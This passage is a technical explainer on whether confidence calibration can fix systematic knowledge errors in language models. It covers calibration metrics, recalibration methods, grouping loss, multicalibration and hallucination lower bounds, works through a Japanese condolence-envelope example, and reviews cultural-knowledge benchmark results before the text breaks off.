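# Whether confidence calibration can correct systematic knowledge errors in language models

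## Calibration, confidence and systematic knowledge errors

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so readers who cannot check an answer need some other sign of how far to trust it. One possible sign is the model's confidence, a number or phrase that expresses how likely its answer is to be correct. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. Engineers have many methods for improving calibration, but it is less clear how much these methods help when a model is wrong about a whole class of facts.

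Suppose a shopper in Japan asks an online store's assistant which envelope to use for condolence money, and the assistant recommends, with 95% confidence, one with a *chō-musubi*. Japanese custom reserves that knot for occasions people expect to recur. A funeral calls for a different knot, the *musubi-kiri*, so the advice could offend the bereaved family. The envelope example comes from *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 1,064 questions about local culture in 11 language groups. Both the example and the 95% figure are hypothetical, but models do fail questions of this sort. *MSQA* lists among its representative errors a question in Malay about how many times mourners in a Murut community of Borneo strike a gong for a dead man, and how many for a dead woman. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a test built on Korean questions, found that models often put their confidence near 100% when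 they were wrong.

Such errors usually follow a pattern. Chen and colleagues sorted the wrong answers of 21 models by type and found that 47.3% misidentified a custom, belief or symbol, often because the model had substituted a globally familiar one for the local one. Wrong answers that follow a pattern like this, whether by culture, language or type of fact, are systematic knowledge errors rather than chance slips. Many of them concern underrepresented knowledge, meaning facts that appear rarely or never in the model's training text.

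### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

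A model can have any one of accuracy, calibration and discrimination without the others. Take three imaginary models that each answer 100 questions (the table also gives two scores, ECE and Brier, which the next paragraphs define):

| Model | Right answers | Stated confidence | ECE (points) | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 50 | 95% on right answers, 85% on wrong ones | 45 | 1 | 0.36 |
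| C | 90 | 60% on every answer | 30 | 0.5 | 0.18 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. Model B's confidence separates every right answer from every wrong one, but a user who took 85% at face value would accept 50 false answers. Model C is by far the most accurate, but its confidence is lower than its accuracy.

Recalibration adjusts confidence scores after training without changing the model's weights, and it is easy for B. A rule that turns 95% into 100% and 85% into 0% would make B perfectly calibrated while keeping its perfect discrimination, but B's 50 wrong answers would still be wrong. No such rule can help A, because A gives all 100 answers the same 50% confidence and a rule that uses only that score must treat them alike.

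The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort $n$ answers into $K$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence, and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_k) - \mathrm{conf}(B_k)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_k|$ is the number of answers in bin $k$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_k)$ is the share that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_k)$ is their average confidence. Model B's 100 answers fall into two bins of 50, with gaps between accuracy and average confidence of 5 and 85 points, so its ECE is 45 points.

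A reliability diagram plots the same bins as dots, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Dots on the diagonal indicate good calibration, dots below it overconfidence, and dots above it underconfidence. Model B would have one dot slightly above the diagonal, at 95% confidence and 100% accuracy, and another far below it. Model A would have a single dot exactly on the diagonal and would look perfectly calibrated. The spread of the dots and the number of answers in each bin also matter when judging a diagram.

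ECE ignores the direction of the gap, so *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) also reports overconfidence, defined as average confidence minus accuracy. The study tested 11 models on six sets of English questions. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, but the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one task, a model guesses how long a person will live and states how likely the guess is to fall within a given range of the truth. For the narrowest range, average confidence was 34.2%, while the actual probability, based on US life tables, was 9.6%. A plausible explanation, which psychologists first proposed for the same pattern in people, is that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. If that also holds for obscure facts, a good average ECE on ordinary questions is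 weak evidence about the envelope.

The Brier score takes each answer separately, with no bins. If $p_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

and lower is better. It depends on accuracy as well as on confidence, which is why Model C has the lowest score in the table despite an ECE of 30 points. So a better Brier score can come from better answers or from better numbers attached to the same answers, and one has to look at accuracy to know which.

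The score has a useful property. Suppose an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model states $p$. The expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. For this reason, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains, training a model's stated confidence on the Brier score pushes it towards the true chance that the answer is correct. That is a fact about the number, for whatever answer the model happens to give. An assistant that recommends the *chō-musubi* and puts its confidence at 0% gets a perfect score on the question.

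Real models, like Model A, can be well calibrated but poor at discrimination. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared several kinds of confidence on 842 factual and mathematical questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. The models' stated confidence had an ECE of 3.3 points. Agreement among repeated answers had a higher ECE, 6.8 points, but a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171) and about twice the resolution, the component of the Brier score that rewards confidence for separating likely successes from likely failures. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to average accuracy. After recalibration, it never rose above 50% in nine of the ten subsets. The models were small ones from the Qwen2.5 family, so the exact figures may not carry over to large systems, but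 the ECE formula allows any model to get a low ECE by keeping its confidence near its average accuracy.

### Where the number comes from

Researchers obtain confidence in five main ways, and it matters which, because the results often disagree.

The oldest source of confidence scores is token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one given the text so far. For an answer of $m$ tokens with probabilities $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_m$, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) takes the geometric mean, $\exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \ln \ell_i\right)$. This measures how expected the wording is, rather than the answer, so if a correct answer has several natural phrasings, each may get a modest probability.

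Verbalized confidence is confidence that the model states in words or numbers. Chen and colleagues ask for an answer and an integer from 0 to 100. This method works on commercial models whose internals outsiders can't access, which is why *Beyond Calibration* (2026), a study of confidence in Marathi, uses it despite its known limitations. These limitations are serious. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. The correlations between the resulting rankings ran from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings. In the numeric format, 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher. The pass format gave one point for a right answer and deducted two for a wrong one, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. The models still passed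 on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model's stated confidence is more reliable than its token probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports that stated confidence can be better calibrated in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings to turn a raw model into an assistant, because this training can worsen the calibration of token probabilities. However, *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which models' explicit judgements about language were less reliable than their token probabilities.

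A third way to estimate confidence is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its sampling, and count how often the answers agree. If eight of ten samples give the same answer, confidence is 80%. A refinement called semantic entropy first groups the samples by meaning, so that different wordings of the same answer count as agreement. The method fails on self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that the model repeats every time, because it gives them a confidence of 100%. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that these errors stay as frequent or become more frequent in larger models, and that four representative error detection methods all struggled with them.

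Researchers can also measure a model's confidence by showing it the question and its own answer, asking whether the answer is true, and reading the probability it assigns to the word "true". The model judges the answer with the same knowledge it used to write it, so there is little reason to expect it to catch something it has learned wrong.

The last method is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as correctness, from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). A probe needs access to those activations and a supply of labelled examples, and it is not always clear what it detects. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree, and looked for the earliest layer of the network at which this worked. On factual questions, in 9 of 11 cases, the probe at that layer did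 no better than a classifier that saw only the words of the question. This makes it harder to show that a model has some inner sense of what it knows. It may be less of a problem for correcting patterned errors, because a question's topic, such as a Murut funeral, can itself be a good reason to lower the confidence score.

### Three causes of systematic knowledge errors

A model may be wrong about the envelope because the custom was missing from its training text or appeared too rarely for the model to learn it. Chen and colleagues searched for direct English evidence on their 913 non-English questions and found it for only 43, so a model trained mainly on English text had few chances to learn the answers. The model still answers. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for fabricated answers, lists unseen or limited knowledge among their main sources.

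Alternatively, the model may have learned a falsehood. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of factual errors in language models, divides the training data into a correct part and an incorrect part, and considers an item that occurs only in the incorrect part. If the only three web pages about condolence envelopes all show the wrong knot, a model that learns them faithfully will be wrong. This seems a real risk for thinly documented subjects, where there are few other pages to contradict a mistake.

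The third possibility is that the model has stored the right answer but does not produce it, which is called latent knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with Wikipedia passages that stop just before a given fact. The model either continues the passage or answers a question placed at the end of it, and the fact counts as encoded if the model supplies it more than half the time in either task. The fact counts as known only if the model can answer four separate questions about it, which vary in wording and direction ("Which band played first at this club?" and "Where did this band first play?"). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without step-by-step reasoning. The facts all came from Wikipedia, so the high encoding rate may not hold for facts from other sources.

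It is hard to tell which cause produced a given error. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs no access to the model's internals, which is to rephrase the question, vary the instructions and sampling settings, and see whether any version produces the right answer. The paper calls the original error a semantic illusion if one does, and a confabulation if none does and the model never expresses doubt. But a confabulation could reflect a fact the model never encountered, a falsehood it learned, or a stored fact that none of the tested prompts retrieved. Testing more prompts can turn a confabulation into an illusion but never the reverse, so the confabulation rate is an upper limit on what a model cannot access. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by whether the model has the knowledge and whether it is certain,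 and has a similar limitation, because its category for confident errors without knowledge includes both memorized falsehoods and plausible inventions.

Calibration has different evidence to use in each case. Where the model never learned the fact, there may be signs of ignorance, such as rare names in the question, low token probabilities, or samples that name several different knots. A method that detects these signs can lower the confidence, and perhaps stop the assistant from answering, but it cannot supply the correct knot, the *musubi-kiri*. The signs can also be absent if the model fills the gap with the same familiar custom every time.

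Probably nothing in a model marks a learned falsehood as false, since the model acquired it in the same way as its true beliefs. Repeated samples give the same wrong answer, and the model confirms that answer when asked whether it is true. Someone outside the model has to know that its answers on the subject tend to be wrong. Even then, standard recalibration methods such as temperature scaling, which rescales all the scores with a single setting, cannot treat a falsehood held at 95% confidence differently from a correct answer at the same 95%. The error that remains when one score covers both kinds of answer is called the grouping loss.

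Calibration is most likely to help when a model has stored a fact but fails to produce it. Low confidence can prompt a second attempt, with different wording or more reasoning, which may produce the right answer. The retry corrects the error, but calibration helps select which answers to retry. This works only when confidence in the wrong answer is low, and Simhi and colleagues find that models also make errors with high certainty on facts they have demonstrably stored.

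### Four outcomes that people call a correction

Researchers do not agree on what counts as fixing a systematic knowledge error. Kim and colleagues use the word "mitigation" only for interventions that turn an incorrect answer into a correct one. Other researchers may say that a method reduces errors because it makes the model decline more questions. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 researchers who had published on the subject, and 23 thought that confident errors should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work.

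The assistant may change its answer and recommend the *musubi-kiri*. Accuracy over all questions rises, and the shopper can benefit without knowing how to interpret probabilities.

A recalibrated model may give the same wrong answer with lower confidence, say 30%. Expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score can therefore improve greatly while accuracy stays the same. A user benefits only if she sees the confidence score, believes it and has another source to consult.

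A model may abstain, which means withholding the answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Abstention lowers coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and can reduce the number of right answers as well as wrong ones. Chen and colleagues therefore count wrong and withheld answers separately. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 48.1% of the questions right and 34.1% wrong, and gave no definite answer to 17.8%. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.7, got 39.5% right and 21.7% wrong, and gave no definite answer to 38.8%. Counting only wrong answers would show an improvement of 12.4 points and leave out the 8.6-point fall in right answers.

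Finally, the system may send the question to another source, such as a web search, a different model or a person who knows the custom. Whether the shopper gets the right envelope then depends on that source, since confidence determines only when the system asks. Evaluations should therefore measure the accuracy of the whole system and how often it has to ask. The system may also ask for help when the model could have answered correctly without it. Of the 91 papers that Kim and colleagues audited, 15% concluded that models need outside knowledge, but most of those had never checked whether the model would have given the right answer with a different phrasing, instruction or sampling setting.

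## What the mathematics of calibration allows

Most recalibration methods change only the confidence score attached to an answer, so they can't directly correct the advice about the condolence envelope, though they may help someone notice that the advice is doubtful. How much they help depends on what information is used to compute the new score.

### Three recalibration formulas

Before a language model picks a token, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function known as the softmax turns the $K$ logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

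$$p_k(T) = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. Engineers choose $T$ using a held-out set of questions with known answers, usually by maximizing the average log-probability of the right answer.

Suppose the envelope question is multiple choice, and the model gives 95% to the *chō-musubi*, 4% to the correct *musubi-kiri* and 1% to a third knot. At $T = 2$ these become 76%, 16% and 8%. At $T = 5$ they are 52%, 27% and 21%, and as $T$ grows they all approach one third. No temperature puts the *musubi-kiri* first. If two tokens have logits $z_a > z_b$, then $z_a/T > z_b/T$ for any positive $T$, and the softmax preserves that order because the exponential is increasing and both tokens share the same denominator.

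With $K$ options, temperature scaling can't lower the top option's confidence below $1/K$. On a yes/no question, that minimum is 50%, even if the model gets only 30% of such questions right.

Platt scaling is more flexible about the level. It takes one score $z$ for the answer and fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, on held-out data:

$$g(z) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(az + b))}$$

For verbalized confidence, $z$ can be the log-odds of the stated probability $p$, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = -1$, a stated 95% becomes 62% and a stated 70% becomes 36%.

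Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve, only that a higher score should never mean a lower chance of being right. Given confidences $p_i$ and outcomes $o_i$, as in the Brier score, it looks for the function $f$ that solves

$$\min_f \sum_{i=1}^{n} (f(p_i) - o_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to } f(p) \le f(p') \text{ whenever } p < p'$$

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as confidence rises. Suppose a model gives equal numbers of answers at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% confidence, and gets 40%, 55%, 45% and 70% of them right. Accuracy is lower at 80% confidence than at 70%, so isotonic regression merges those two levels and assigns both their average, 50%. The corrected confidences are 40%, 50%, 50% and 70%.

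These methods can greatly reduce calibration error. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) tested them on image and document classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. For one 110-layer network that sorts pictures into 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5 points to 1.3 without changing the predicted class of any picture.

### Why the answer stays the same

Recalibrating a system with a function $g$ changes its confidence in an answer from $p$ to $g(p)$ but leaves the answer the same. This is true for any $g$, because $g$ changes only the confidence.

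If $g$ is strictly increasing, the ranking of answers doesn't change either, because $g(p_i) > g(p_j)$ exactly when $p_i > p_j$. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't change. An abstention rule that answers only above 90% before recalibration also selects the same questions as one that answers only above $g(90\%)$ afterwards. Recalibration is still useful because the operator learns what error rate to expect at each threshold, but it doesn't change the possible trade-offs between keeping right answers and removing wrong ones.

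There are two minor exceptions. The flat steps of isotonic regression create ties, which can change AUROC a little but never reverse the order of two answers. Platt scaling with a negative $a$ reverses the whole ranking, which would happen if the model was wrong more often on the held-out data when it was more confident. This would change an AUROC of 0.3 to 0.7 without changing any answers.

Some systems score several candidate answers and return the highest. A single increasing function applied to all the scores leaves the winner in place, so a method has to treat candidates differently if it is to change the answer. Matrix scaling does this: it replaces the vector of logits $\mathbf{z}$ with $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}$, where held-out data determine the matrix $\mathbf{W}$ and the vector $\mathbf{b}$. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that such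 a linear method preserves the top choice for every possible input only if

$$\mathbf{W} = \beta \mathbf{I} + \mathbf{1}\boldsymbol{\alpha}^{T}, \qquad \mathbf{b} = \gamma \mathbf{1}, \qquad \beta > 0$$

The terms with $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ and $\gamma$ add the same amount to every logit, so the softmax cancels them. That leaves only multiplication by $\beta$, which is temperature scaling with $T = 1/\beta$. Any more general linear method can therefore change answers.

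Calibration methods that change a model's answers don't necessarily correct them. On the 100-class network above, matrix scaling raised the ECE from 16.5 to 25.5 points, and Guo and colleagues attributed this to fitting too many parameters on a small held-out set. They also found that binning methods that recalibrate each class separately tended to change predictions and reduce accuracy.

Language models add a complication, because most answers run over several tokens and engineers apply the temperature at each token. Mattei and Loureiro point out that this differs from applying it to the probabilities of whole answers. For example, a model might start its answer with token A (60%) or token B (40%). B has only one possible continuation, while A has one at 80% and twenty others at 1% each. The most likely whole answer starts with A, at 48% against 40% for the B answer. At $T = 2$ per token,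 the same A answer falls to 17% and the B answer rises to 45%. So the ranking of whole answers can change even though the top token at every step does not. A system that always takes the top token would still give the A answer.

If the system samples instead, temperature affects its output. In the multiple-choice example, sampling at $T = 2$ would give the *musubi-kiri* 16% of the time rather than 4%, but the flatter distribution would also produce more wrong answers on questions where the model's first choice was right.

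### Two cultures and one confidence score

The invariance argument does not establish how good the new confidence is. For example, a model might answer 1,000 questions, 800 about a well-covered culture and 200 about an underrepresented one, with a stated confidence of 95% on every answer. If it gets 90% of the first set right (720 answers) and 30% of the second (60 answers), its overall accuracy is 78%.

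Pooled recalibration fits one function to all 1,000 questions. Every answer has the same score, 95%, so the best such function replaces it with 78%. Separate recalibration fits one function per culture, and replaces 95% with 90% for the well-covered culture and 30% for the other.

| Confidence | ECE (points) | Well-covered culture: confidence minus accuracy | Underrepresented culture: confidence minus accuracy | Brier score | AUROC | Right answers |
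|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on everything | 17 | +5 | +65 | 0.2005 | 0.50 | 780 |
| 78% on everything | 0 | −12 | +48 | 0.1716 | 0.50 | 780 |
| 90% or 30%, by culture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1140 | 0.78 | 780 |

Pooled recalibration reduces the pooled ECE to zero, but the model is still overconfident by 48 points on the underrepresented culture and has become underconfident on the other. The average gap between confidence and accuracy within the two cultures, weighted by the number of questions, rises from 17 points to 19.2. A developer who looked only at the pooled ECE would conclude that the problem was solved.

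The Brier score does register what is left. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, who also measured large gaps in calibration between nationalities, use a decomposition that separates the sources of error. Let $p$ be the stated confidence, $q$ the true chance that a given answer is right, $c$ the average of $q$ over all answers with the same stated confidence, and $o$ the outcome. Then

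$$\mathbb{E}[(p-o)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(p-c)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(c-q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(q-o)^2]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

In the example $p = 0.95$ and $c = 0.78$, while $q$ is 0.9 or 0.3 depending on the culture. The calibration loss is $(0.95 - 0.78)^2 = 0.0289$. The grouping loss is

$$0.8 \times (0.78 - 0.9)^2 + 0.2 \times (0.78 - 0.3)^2 = 0.0576$$

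and the irreducible loss is $0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.1140$. The total is 0.2005, as in the table. Pooled recalibration removes the calibration loss and nothing else. This is true in general, because among all functions of $p$ the one with the lowest expected Brier score is $c$, and $c$ still carries the whole grouping loss. Getting rid of that takes some information other than the score, which here is the culture the question belongs to.

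The true chance $q$ is defined only relative to a description of the question, because a model that always takes its top token either gets a particular question right or it doesn't. The example describes questions by culture alone. If the 200 hard questions were half about festivals (50% right) and half about funerals (10% right), describing them by topic as well would move 0.008 from irreducible loss to grouping loss, and a confidence of 30% would be too low for festivals and too high for funerals. For the same reason, estimates of grouping loss from real data are lower bounds, because they capture only the differences between the subgroups that a person or algorithm has separated.

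The pooled figure also depends on the mix of questions. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution. If the assistant launched in a new country and half its questions were then about the underrepresented culture, accuracy would fall to 60% and the recalibrated confidence of 78% would be 18 points too high.

The same 780 answers are right and the same 220 are wrong in every row of the table, but the rows differ in which answers a confidence threshold can withhold. With separate recalibration, withholding answers below 50% confidence removes 140 wrong answers and 60 right ones. Coverage falls to 80%, and 90% of the remaining answers are right. But all 200 withheld answers are about the underrepresented culture, so people who ask about it get no answer, even in the 60 cases where the model would have been right. If every answer has the same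 confidence, a threshold can only keep them all or withhold them all.

### Multicalibration

Real questions don't come in two neat groups. A question about a Murut funeral belongs to the groups "Borneo", "funerals", "asked in Malay" and "music" at once, and separate recalibration for each would give four different numbers. Multicalibration asks for a single confidence that is calibrated within every group on a list, where the groups may overlap. For a tolerance $\alpha$, it requires that in each group $G$, and at each level of confidence $v$,

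$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,o - p \mid G,\ p = v\,]\,\bigr| \le \alpha$$

leaving aside a small share of the group. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which introduced the idea as a protection against discrimination, deals with predictions about people, such as whether someone will repay a loan. It proves that for any collection of large groups there is a predictor that meets the requirement, and that this predictor need be only slightly more complex than the description of the groups themselves. The same mathematics applies if the event to predict is "this answer is right".

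One way to build such a predictor is to start with any confidence scores, find a group and a confidence level with a gap above $\alpha$, shift those scores by the gap, and repeat. Shifting a share $m$ of the answers by a gap of $\Delta$ lowers the Brier score by $m\Delta^2$. In the two-culture example, starting from 78% on everything, correcting the underrepresented culture's gap of 0.48 lowers the score by $0.2 \times 0.48^2 = 0.0461$. Correcting the other culture's gap of 0.12 lowers it by another 0.0115. The two reductions add up to the grouping loss of 0.0576. Since the Brier score can't go below zero, the procedure has to stop eventually, even when correcting one group disturbs another that overlaps with it.

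The guarantee covers only averages over the listed groups, so a shared 30% could still mask the difference between the festival and funeral questions above if nobody listed them separately. The groups must also be large, and a realistic stream of questions may include too few about the Murut.

Recalibration also needs labelled data. Somebody has to grade the model's answers about a culture to find out that it is right 30% of the time. With 50 graded answers, the usual 95% margin of error around 30% is about 13 points either way. Getting it down to 5 points takes about 320 answers, and more if the model uses many levels of confidence, since each needs its own estimate. If a culture accounts for one question in a thousand, a random sample would need around 320,000 questions to include that many. A developer could collect questions on that culture deliberately, but the graders would still have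 to know its customs. A grader who can mark the *chō-musubi* wrong can often name the right knot, so the same work could have corrected the answers in the sample, although recalibration also adds a warning on questions nobody has graded.

### When calibration does change the answer

Yes/no questions are a special case. If all the questions in the two-culture example had two options, 30% confidence in the model's answer would imply 70% confidence in the other. A system that switched its answer on all 200 questions about the underrepresented culture would then get 140 right instead of 60. With more than two options, low confidence in the *chō-musubi* doesn't indicate which other knot to recommend.

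*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced contextual calibration, which can switch a model's answer by correcting the probability of each label separately. The method first estimates how strongly the model leans towards each label before it has seen a question. To do this, the researcher replaces the question in the prompt with a placeholder such as "N/A" and records the probability of each label. The researcher then divides the label probabilities for a real question by these baseline probabilities.

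Suppose that, for a funeral, the model gives 60% to the *chō-musubi* and 40% to the *musubi-kiri*. With "N/A" in place of the question it gives 80% and 20%, perhaps because the first word is more common in its training text. Then

$$\frac{0.60}{0.80} = 0.75, \qquad \frac{0.40}{0.20} = 2$$

and after rescaling so that they sum to 1, the probabilities are 27% and 73%. The answer flips to the *musubi-kiri*, which is correct. In terms of logits, the method adds a different constant to each label, which is exactly what the result of Mattei and Loureiro rules out for a method that must preserve answers.

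Contextual calibration reduces a model's preference for certain labels regardless of the question. This preference can come from the prompt, for instance when most of the worked examples, or the last one, have the same label. It can also come from the training text, where some words are more frequent than others. In tests of a 175-billion-parameter model with no worked examples, contextual calibration raised accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9% on sorting news stories by topic and from 47.4% to 57.4% on classifying questions.

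It would be a mistake to read this as a cure for false beliefs about customs, though.

 

If the model gives each knot 50% when the input is "N/A" but gives the *chō-musubi* 95% when it reads about the funeral, the error comes from what the model associates with funerals, and dividing by equal baselines changes nothing. The correction can also make a right answer wrong. If the question is about the birth of a child, where the *chō-musubi* is right, and the model gives it 75%, correcting with the 80/20 baseline lowers that to 43% and raises the wrong knot to 57%. The method is also easiest to apply when the possible answers form a short, fixed list, but people seldom ask about customs that way.

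### Lower bounds on errors about rare facts

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) argues that calibration, in one sense of the word, forces a model to make errors. The paper considers facts that follow no rule, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Nobody can work out such a fact from other facts, so a model has to guess unless the fact was in its training data.

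The setting is deliberately ideal. The training set consists of $n$ documents drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Each document contains at most one such fact and no falsehoods. The model writes without a prompt. There are far more plausible falsehoods than facts, and in the simplest version, every statement the model hasn't seen is equally likely to be true.

The argument turns on how much of the distribution the training set missed. A classical estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. If many facts have turned up only once so far, further documents will probably bring many new ones. Let $\widehat{MF}$ be this share. A calibrated model has to reserve about that much probability for statements it has not seen. It can't tell which of them are true, and most are false, so nearly all of the reserved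 probability goes to falsehoods. With probability at least 99% over training sets,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where a hallucination is a plausible but false statement. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear exactly once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it writes about. Kalai and Vempala also construct a calibrated model whose rate is no higher than $\widehat{MF}$, so nobody can prove a much better bound in general.

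"Calibration" has a different meaning here than in the rest of the subject. It compares the probability that the model generates a statement with how often that statement occurs in natural text. A true statement about an obscure person might correctly have a probability of one in a billion in this sense, while the right confidence in it, as an answer to a question, is close to 100%. A model can have one kind of calibration without the other. A model that picks a stranger's birthday at random from 365 dates and states a confidence of 1/365 has perfectly calibrated confidence, but is wrong 364 times out of 365. The theorem concerns whether the model produces the falsehood, not any confidence it might state.

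Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know". They compare generating answers with a simpler task, which is to judge whether a given answer is valid when half the examples are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can do this task if one counts an answer as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the error rate on this judging task, then the share of false answers the model generates satisfies

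$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |\mathcal{V}_c|}{\min_c |\mathcal{E}_c|} - \delta$$

where $\mathcal{V}_c$ and $\mathcal{E}_c$ are the valid and erroneous answers to prompt $c$. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration, but only at that one threshold: it is the difference between how much probability the model and the training distribution place on answers above it. This is a much weaker requirement than a low ECE. A model that gives every possible answer the same probability has $\delta = 0$.

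For facts with no pattern, the bound becomes more concrete. Assume that each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and one way of writing it. Let $\mathrm{sr}$ be the number of prompts that appear exactly once in the training data with a real answer, divided by the number $N$ of training examples. Then, again with probability at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} + \delta \ge \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

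where $m$ is the number of possible wrong answers to the prompt that has the fewest. With a billion training examples on birthdays, of which 20% are one-off mentions, the error rate must be at least about 18.9% minus $\delta$. The older formula would give nothing useful here. There are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so its third term alone is 300/364, or 0.82.

It's less clear what these theorems imply for local customs. They apply to arbitrary facts, and Kalai and Vempala stress that there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear more than once or that follow from a rule. The choice of knot follows from a rule about whether people would want the occasion to happen again, so a model that had learned the rule could apply it to a ceremony it had never read about. Models also tend to make patterned errors about customs by substituting a familiar one,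 whereas the theory assumes that unseen facts have no pattern to exploit.

The theory also defines truth narrowly. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, a fact in the original framework is any statement that the distribution of documents can produce. If every web page about condolence envelopes showed the wrong knot, that knot would count as a fact, and a model that repeated it would not be hallucinating. The bounds therefore apply to knowledge missing from the training data and don't count learned falsehoods as errors.

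The bounds do not make errors inevitable, and Kalai and colleagues explicitly reject that reading. A system built from a database of questions and answers plus a calculator could respond "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Its $\delta$ would be large because it would not match the distribution of text, but its users would have no reason to mind. The bounds are most relevant to base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. The objective at that stage rewards matching the distribution of text and so pushes $\delta$ towards zero. Later training can move a model away from that distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing partly because most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, so they propose stated penalties for wrong answers.

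Abstaining loses few correct answers for the facts in these theorems, since a random guess at a birthday is right only once in 365 tries. It loses more in the two-culture example, where the model's answers about the underrepresented culture are right 30% of the time.

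## Tests of released models on cultural and rare knowledge

The theorems do not show how real models behave on questions about customs, where a model can substitute a familiar pattern for a fact it lacks. Several research groups have tested released models on such questions, and some also recorded the models' stated confidence.

### Accuracy and confidence on local facts

*MSQA*, the benchmark behind the envelope example, covers English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Indonesian and Malay. Chen and colleagues had native speakers write the questions from local sources such as official records, dictionaries, regional forums and folklore sites. Each question has one short answer that should not change over time. All 21 models answered every question five times in the question's language, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, graded the answers. Human annotators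 agreed with 98% of its grades in a sample of 600.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also got the best result, with 67.9% right, and the annotators found no sign of bias towards its own answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came second with 55.1%, and the two weakest models got 24.9%.

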